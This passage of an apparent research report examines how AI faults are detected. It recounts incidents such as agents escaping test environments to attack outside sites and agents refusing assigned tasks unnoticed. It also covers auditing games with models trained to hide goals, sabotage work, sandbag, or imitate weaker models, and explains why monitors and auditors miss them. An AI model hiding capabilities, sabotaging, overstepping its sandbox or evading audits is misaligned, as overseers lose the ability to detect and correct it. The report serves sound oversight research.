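Much of this judgement depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood complained in its first draft that crucial facts were missing, and OpenAI then added the most important ones to its post. Redwood thought even the final version would not convince a reader who suspected the company of choosing its evidence to look good.

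Neither company found its fault through a scheduled review. OpenAI can easily repeat its scan on every new training run, but the scan detects only this one fault.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic first released models protected by its biological-weapons filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the 133 million conversations between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The assumption that the filters covered these conversations was therefore wrong from the start.

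The February 2026 risk report, published about nine months into the gap, is the clearest case of a scheduled review missing a fault. After Anthropic learned of the gap, it revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is noted. The revised rating was no higher than "low", but the original had relied on an incorrect description of the safeguards.

The August report brought the gap to public attention, along with several other failures. In one case, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and their operators didn't realise until a manual review three days later. In another, an error in the training data taught Mythos 5 some of the bad behaviour it was supposed to learn to recognise, and Anthropic caught the problem during training. The report also lists a group of AI agents that had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

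This suggests that scheduled reports are useful for disclosing problems as well as detecting them. Anthropic's staff had found these problems in other ways and at other times, but without a report to write, the company could have fixed the smaller ones and never mentioned them. thezvi, who was sceptical of the reports at first, changed his mind for roughly this reason.

### A company checks its own compliance

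Anthropic's review of the first year of its safety policy, published in October 2024, comes closest in this record to a scheduled review that found faults on its own. The assumption was that staff had followed the policy, which was then about 13 months old, so it can't have been false for longer than that. Anthropic's own staff did the checking, and no earlier review of the same kind had missed the problems.

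Of the four shortfalls they found, the late tests have received the most attention, perhaps because a three-day delay is easy to grasp. Another was that it was unclear how staff should record changes to the provisional tests named in the policy. More seriously, Anthropic said that some tests may have left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as having it reason step by step before it answers, so the company may have underestimated how close its models were to dangerous thresholds. Anthropic concluded that none of the shortfalls had posed more than a minimal risk.

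The review shows that staff can find real departures from a written rule by comparing their work with it, but it could find only departures from what the policy said. A missed deadline is hard to overlook when the deadline is in writing. If everybody wrongly believes a network is closed, however, someone reading documents wouldn't notice any broken rule.

### Outsiders read the argument

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments repeatedly since 2025, with varying access. Each time, it checked the assumption that the published evidence supports the published conclusion.

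METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, and thought the redactions justified on balance. It also reports that the exchange led to several revisions of both its review and Anthropic's report. The process helped establish that graders had seen Opus 4's chain of thought, a finding Redwood Research credits jointly to METR and Anthropic. The cause seems to have been confusion inside Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid such exposure at all.

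In March 2026, METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again found the evidence generally clear, with places where more analysis would help (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). But neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into somebody's systems two months earlier, so the report did not account for it. An outside reviewer can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but has little chance of finding an event that the company itself has missed.

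METR's review of the February risk report was more critical. The report's chapter on automated research argued that there was very little danger of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, about three months after Anthropic's own experts and executives had approved the report, METR wrote that it did not think the chapter adequately supported that conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a safety argument is flawed if readers can't get from its evidence to its conclusion.

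Two more reviews, of quite different depth, followed in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

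METR's study of research speed took 11 weeks and drew on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, commenting on her METR colleagues' report, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its policy's threshold of a doubling in pace.

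METR's study is not clear evidence that outsiders caught something Anthropic's August report had missed. Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September. METR's data also included two models that finished training after the August report's coverage date, so some of the difference may reflect later progress. The interval around 1.9 also includes values above and below 2. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy. METR's study did at least make it much harder to treat the question as settled until the next scheduled report.

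In the two reviews that challenged Anthropic most, in May and November, METR had more than the report to work from. Two reviews are too few to show that this access led to the stronger challenges. Both also covered automated research, which may simply be where Anthropic's argument was weakest.

### When a stranger notices first

OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face through its own monitoring. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). That was nine days after the attack began, compared with seven months in Anthropic's case. But Hugging Face was able to notice the attack and willing to disclose it publicly, while two of the victims in Anthropic's case noticed nothing.

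Outsiders have found other cases. The UK's AISI reported a separate incident while testing Mythos 5. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's. Agents that act on the open internet leave traces on other people's machines, so outsiders have some chance of discovering what they did. But nobody outside the company could have seen that a filter was off or that a grader was reading the wrong text.

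When Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and similar cases in October, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### Sorting the cases by trigger

The table below groups the main cases by what led to the discovery. Only one came from a scheduled review, but this is weak evidence that scheduled reviews don't work, because companies choose most of what they disclose and routine catches are rarely news. If a quarterly check finds a broken filter and an engineer repairs it that afternoon, the public will probably never hear of it, while a break-in at another company is much harder to keep quiet. The error in Mythos 5's training data became public only because Anthropic had a risk report to write.

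The rows are not independent either, because the triggered reviews all go back to the Hugging Face breach. Without it, the table would look very different. Anthropic appears far more often than any other company, but it publishes more about its own mistakes than most developers do, so its share of the rows is a poor measure of how many it makes. The table also omits faults that nobody has found, which have the longest delays.

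These biases affect the right-hand column less, because it covers faults known to have existed when a check took place. Even there, the earlier check was often meant to find something else.

| What led to the discovery | Assumption that failed | Detection delay | Had an earlier check passed over it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Anthropic's staff followed its testing policy (2024) | Up to 13 months | No |
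| Triggered review | Anthropic's cyber tests had no internet access: first three incidents | About three months for the earliest | Yes, routine testing before release |
| Triggered review, while gathering records for METR | The same: fourth incident | About seven months | Yes, testing before release and the July search |
| Triggered review | Anthropic's models would not send false information to real websites during tests | 72 days | The July search covered only cyber tests |
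| Automated scan | OpenAI's graders did not see chains of thought | Until after several models were released | Yes, the checks before those releases |
| Outsider (Hugging Face) | OpenAI's agents stayed inside their test environment | Nine days | No scheduled check is known |
| Outsider (METR) | The February risk report supported its conclusion on automated research | About three months | Yes, Anthropic's internal approval |
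| Staff, during development of a later model | Anthropic's graders did not see chains of thought: the 8% error | Through the release of two models | Yes, the release review of Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, between scheduled reports | Biological-weapons filters covered contractors' conversations | About 11 months | Yes, the February risk report |

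## When a fault is known to be there, how often do checks find it?

Nobody can calculate a detection probability from the incidents AI companies disclose, because nobody knows how many faults are still undiscovered. A yearly review that finds four problems might have found all of them or four out of forty. To measure detection, researchers plant faults, or use records in which they already know what changed, and count how often a check finds the fault or change. They can also include cases with no fault to measure how often the check raises false alarms.

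### The 2025 auditing game

In a blind *auditing game*, one team builds a model with a hidden fault, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers gave their model a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, even where the scoring was wrong. They first trained it on invented documents that described flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general goal and not just the specific exploits it was trained on.

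Four teams had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour in a model with a hidden goal and explain its cause. Three of them had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They searched the training data, tried to trick the model in conversation, and used interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a model is representing internally. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it didn't find the goal.

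An outside evaluator who gets only the public version of a model is in much the same position as the fourth team. But one team is very little evidence about restricted access, and the three successes are not much stronger evidence about full access. If each team with full access had only a 50% chance of success, all three would still succeed one time in eight. The fourth team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't separate their effects.

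### Automated auditors

Human teams can't play the same game twice, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. An agent with conversation, interpretability and data-search tools found the same hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and tended to stick to its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate the agent's ability.

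A different agent held hundreds of probing conversations to look for anything odd, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. However, a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced to pick out the real problems.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 target models instead of one. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained the model not to disclose it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

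The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. A model may reveal in plain text what it has learned to hide in conversation.

Tools that inspect the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models with tougher training against confession. In the 2025 game, by contrast, the teams with access to the weights did best. Access probably helps only auditors who can use it well, and the agent often couldn't. In two-thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, it never tried the tool. It also couldn't search the training data, which Anthropic had found was important for winning the earlier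 game.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then from training that penalised confession. In that group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group future frontier models will resemble.

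Different methods were also better at finding different faults. Using conversation alone, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated tool called Petri, it found the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37, largely because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions. If runs are independent, two audits by conversation would find the deference 46% of the time, while one audit of each kind would find it 74% of the time, which supports varying the method from one review to the next.

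### Testing a company's own audit

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The test used five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not learned to conceal it. The other two were benign.

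Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by coin toss. He put the probability of being a saboteur at more than 97% for each actual saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model.

The automated part identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and even statements of intent, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts and averaged their scores. Bowman found it by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores.

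The benign models made the task harder than usual, because they misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. Scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from the released version of Sonnet 4.5. But the task was also easier in one way, because none of the saboteurs was trying to hide.

### Spotting deliberate underperformance

Auditors did much worse against models designed to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game led by AISI on sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is.

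One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain tests unless their input contained a secret trigger, and imitated a weaker model's answers so that their mistakes looked natural. The other three were honest, but two of those had distracting habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the honest models from the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, question the models and use simple detectors trained on their internal activity.

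The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. In their report, they confidently recommended deploying only one model, the sandbagger they had missed. The internal detectors pointed to deception by one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

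The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer from a test and checked whether its scores jumped. This helped them catch the sandbagger they had missed and clear one of the honest models. But they also became less suspicious of the sandbagger they had already caught, and ran out of time to try the method that would probably have exposed it. They classified two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

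Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer restored full performance in both sandbaggers, as long as the answer came from the test in question. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in scores doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models this way before measuring what they can do. A developer whose model had failed a simulated network attack ten times could train a copy on one successful attack and repeat the test, without deciding whether the original was sandbagging.

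### The cost of false alarms

False alarms matter more when faults are rare, as they presumably are in most routine reviews. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) concerns customers who misuse a developer's fine-tuning service to make a model harmful. AI agents examined each customer's training data and the model before and after training. They caught about 50% of the attacks while flagging 1% of the harmless jobs.

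Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce mostly false alarms if only one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious. Out of 100,000 jobs, the agents would catch 50 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 21 would be real. After dismissing twenty false alarms, a reviewer might not check the next one very carefully.

### Known changes in hospitals

Studies of hospital AI offer evidence about faults that nobody planted. Hospitals know when a new disease arrived or when they changed a blood test, so researchers can check afterwards whether a monitor would have detected the change.

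Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a model to check 239,235 chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The X-rays came from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and were taken before and after Covid-19 arrived. The model's average accuracy, measured by AUROC (where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect), hardly changed during the first wave. A second program, which compared recent images and the model's outputs with earlier ones, detected the change in the data, though with a delay. It didn't require the patients' diagnoses, which can take weeks to establish.

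The average stayed level partly because it combined scores for many conditions. In another experiment, the researchers increased the share of patients from particular hospital sites. Average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual conditions changed more. A company that tracks a chatbot's overall refusal rate could miss a problem in its Portuguese responses for the same reason.

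The program that monitored the data also had weaknesses. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. It detected a 40% increase in male patients with samples of 4,000 images, but none of the increases the researchers tried with samples of 500. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, which would further delay detection.

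Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks. A similar monitor detected differences in patients' ages and in where they had come from, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It detected nothing when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, which doctors use to look for heart damage. The monitor may have missed this change, or the new test may have barely altered the data the model received.

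The monitor also missed the pandemic when the researchers pooled all the data from that period. The change appeared, in April 2020, only when the monitor used 14-day windows. Averaging over too long a period can therefore hide a change, as can averaging an accuracy score over too many conditions.

Some of the detected changes substantially worsened the model's performance. After the changes in blood testing, its AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After one of those changes, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

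AI developers could use the same approach by comparing what customers ask now with what testers asked before release. If the share of requests in Portuguese doubled, that would be a good reason to rerun the Portuguese tests. But this kind of monitor can't show whether a change matters. It can also raise false alarms. Both hospital studies used the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, at which a daily monitor would raise an alert on about 18 days a year even if nothing had changed.

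| Study | Fault | Access | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Hidden goal | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | No fault-free model |
| Marks and colleagues | Hidden goal | Conversation only | 0 of 1 team | No fault-free model |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The same hidden goal | Agent with internal tools and data search | 13%; 42% when pooled | No fault-free model |
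| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | Agent, conversation only | 35.5% | No fault-free models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | Agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% | No fault-free models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage | Person with automated agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Sandbagging | Weights, but no training allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
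| Taylor and colleagues | Sandbagging | Training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* | Malicious fine-tuning | Training data; model before and after | About 50% | 1% |
| Kore and colleagues | Arrival of Covid-19 | Images and model outputs | Yes, with a delay | 5% per test, by design |
| Subasri and colleagues | Three changes in blood testing | Model outputs | 2 of 3 | 5% per test, by design |

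### Do these rates apply to routine reviews?

In the auditing games, the auditors knew or suspected that something was wrong with a model. Routine reviewers usually have no reason to think so, and they don't know what kind of fault to look for. Results from Anthropic's agents give a rough idea of how much that matters. When researchers named a behaviour and asked an agent to build a test for it, the test separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. When an agent had to discover the hidden goal, it succeeded in 13% of runs. The two tasks differ in other ways, so being told what to look for probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

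The players could also concentrate on one question. AISI's auditors spent an average of 32 person-hours on each model in the first phase, looking only for sandbagging, whereas someone preparing a quarterly report has to cover topics ranging from biological weapons to staff complaints. Wrong guesses also do a player little harm. The agent in *AuditBench* could make nine bad guesses and still win, but a reviewer who made nine false accusations for each real fault would soon be unable to make a convincing case for delaying a release. Reviewers are therefore likely to want stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and so to miss more faults.

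For these reasons, the rates in the table are probably upper bounds for a routine review that uses similar methods on similar faults. This is clearest for the saboteurs that Bowman caught, since they didn't try to hide. It is less clear for AISI's game, where one team set out to deceive the other, because most accidental faults don't disguise themselves. AISI's rules also barred the auditors from comparing a model with the original it came from, but a company's reviewers can compare this quarter's model with last quarter's, which is the obvious way to look for drift. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an agent identified the subject of a model's fine-tuning more accurately by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the training than by prompting the model. They add that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges by itself.

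A single average rate would also be misleading, because some faults are much harder to find than others. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes a model that is misaligned in most situations from one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. An audit has many chances to find the first kind, but it might never create the circumstances that reveal the second. For the second kind, Anthropic relies more on trial use inside the company and on monitoring.

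Hard-to-find faults account for most of the delay. In *AuditBench*, conversation alone found the animal-welfare behaviour 94% of the time and the deference 27% of the time, an average of 60%. With reviews every six months, the detection-delay formula gives a mean delay of about seven months at that average rate. But calculating the delay separately for each behaviour gives about 3 months for animal welfare and 20 for deference, an average of nearly a year.

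In all of the auditing games, the fault was inside the model. Many of the faults AI companies have disclosed were elsewhere, such as in a network connection that should have been closed or a filter that didn't run. An auditor could question a model at length without discovering either. To measure how often reviews find faults like these, a company could disconnect a filter on a test copy of its system and see how long its staff take to notice.

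## What do studies of inspection and audit in other fields show?

Governments have inspected factories, hospitals and power stations for decades, and researchers have studied what those inspections achieve. Some studies count the problems inspectors find, some measure changes in behaviour, and some estimate the harm prevented, such as injuries. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Inspectors could find many faults that nobody fixes, or find none because managers fixed them just before the visit.

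### Workplace inspections and injuries

Safety inspectors in California choose some workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in high-injury industries with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

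In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) likened the analysis to that of a clinical trial. The comparison is slightly generous, because researchers running a trial know who was eligible for random selection but not chosen. Levine and colleagues didn't have that list, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one from the same industry and region. For this reason, a Department of Labor review of the study classes it as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The review does consider the matching well done, since injuries in the two groups of firms had followed similar trends before the inspections.

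The same three researchers later studied a federal programme, and this time they knew which workplaces had not been selected in the lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 workplaces with unusually high injury rates. Between 2001 and 2010, the government used a lottery to decide which of them to inspect each year. Over the year of the inspection and the following three, the workplaces it chose had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those it did not choose. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, which implies a 4% reduction at those they visited, or 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection.

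This result just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The true effect may be somewhat larger than 4%, because within the next three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the draw. The two studies counted different injuries at different kinds of workplace, so their results needn't match. But the study that found the smaller effect, less than half the size of the other, was larger and better designed, so it is probably the better guide to what an inspection does.

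Inspections can be worth their cost even if their effect is small. At about $3,400 per inspection, the government spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, not counting employers' repair costs.

Both studies measured harm prevented, which is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure, but they can't show how inspections prevented it. Inspectors may have found hazards that managers had missed, or managers may have dealt with hazards they already knew about because they feared a fine. Only the first explanation would be evidence that inspections detect drift.

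### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) asked whether these auditors told the truth, and whether changing who chose and paid them would make them more truthful.

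The audit system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

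To find out, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat auditors' measurements at the same places. The results for airborne particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, were striking:

| Particle readings at factories under the old system | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

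The auditors apparently invented readings just below the pollution limit, which would pass without attracting attention. A cluster there isn't proof of fraud, because factories might spend exactly enough on pollution control to pass. But in that case the repeat measurements would have clustered there too, and they were widely spread. Some were much lower than the auditors' figures, which suggests that auditors wrote down a narrow pass even for clean factories because that was cheaper than measuring.

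The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced *back-checks*, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
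- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Judging roughly from the averages, auditors under the old system reported violations only about 35% as often as the back-checks found them, compared with about 86% under the new one.

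Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at factories in the new system than at those in the old one, so the improvement wasn't due only to more honest firms joining the experiment. A firm's reports depended on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work, even though its training and equipment were the same under both systems.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. That comparison wasn't randomised, though, and some of the other changes probably wouldn't work alone. For instance, if factories could still choose their auditors, a central fund would pay for lenient ones.

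About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.40). A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

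The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains why. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to lose from an honest report, and they made almost all of the reductions.

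Duflo and colleagues measured both the problems found and the reduction in harm in the same experiment, which is rare. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment lasted two years, and they warn that over a longer period the engineers doing the back-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

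### Two hospital studies that seem to disagree

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients do better during these inspections. The study used 2008–2012 records for 1,984 hospitals from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. It compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*.

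Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. That is about one fewer death for every 550 patients. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment, that fall was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74). Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, so the lower death rates don't seem to come from turning people away.

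Barnett and colleagues measured the harm prevented, but they couldn't identify what the staff had done differently. In *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard's account of the research, Miller notes that the effect did not seem to come from the things inspectors look at, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses were more careful because somebody was watching. If so, the benefit did not depend on inspectors finding anything, and it probably faded after they left. A lasting improvement would have lowered deaths in the three weeks after the visit too, which would have narrowed the difference.

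A randomised trial in Denmark tested whether surprise hospital inspections find more problems than announced ones. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals. They gave each hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let it assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before the meeting. The inspectors came to 11 hospitals on those days and to the other 12 about three months early.

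The inspectors checked 113 indicators in each department they visited, making 16,202 usable measurements. Hospitals fell short on 4.0% of these measurements in surprise visits and 3.5% in announced ones. In the statistical analysis, the difference was about 0.6 percentage points, well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.54). The researchers also found no significant difference on the standards most important for patient safety.

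The trial is weaker evidence against surprise visits than it first appears. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer problems in surprise visits to 2.5 points more. This rules out the five-point gap the researchers had expected, but an increase from 3.5% to 6% would still mean that surprise visits found about 70% more problems. The number of measurements also overstates the strength of the evidence, because results from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial.

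A more basic problem is also that the researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect any hospital's accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. If nobody prepares for an announced visit, inspectors will find nothing extra on a surprise visit. In the United States, by contrast, a hospital can lose its accreditation, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* describes staff on high alert when inspectors arrive.

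The two studies are therefore compatible. The American study compared deaths in weeks with and without inspectors, while the Danish study compared the problems inspectors recorded on two kinds of visit. A surprise visit prevents staff from preparing in advance, but they can still change their behaviour once they see the inspector. Neither study compared what inspectors see with what happens when staff don't know that anyone is watching. That comparison would require records that staff produce anyway, like those used to measure deaths in the American study.

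### New York City's audits of hiring software

The closest precedent for auditing AI is Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023. Employers who rely heavily on software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year and must publish the results. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. For example, if it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

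For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these audits as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers and found audits from 18, or about 5%. Only 13 employers had posted the required notice telling applicants about the software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count that found 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

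The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably don't use such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them, because it covers a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor, overrules a human judgement or is the sole basis for the decision. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one.

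Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8, and a common rule of thumb is to investigate ratios below that. The software might be that fair, but an employer with a bad result has good reason to keep it private, since publishing it could invite a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general. The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad ratio after publishing it.

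DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, of how New York City had enforced the law. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, city officials had caught at most about 6% of the problems.

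This low figure doesn't necessarily mean the problems were hard to find. The city had written a workbook for these checks and had a technology office that officials could consult, but they used neither. Someone who counted only completed reviews would have recorded 32 checks and a compliance rate of 97%.

The city relied mostly on triggered reviews, waiting for complaints before investigating. To test the complaint system, the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of these calls never reached the responsible department, so a lack of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

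All of this evidence concerns whether employers published audits and whether officials found faults in them. It doesn't show whether the law made hiring any fairer.

### The ten-yearly review of nuclear plants

Most inspections check whether a plant still meets the standard it had to meet when it opened. Many countries also require nuclear operators to assess, about every ten years, whether that standard is still good enough. European Union law has required this since 2014, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a guide to these assessments, which it calls *periodic safety reviews*.

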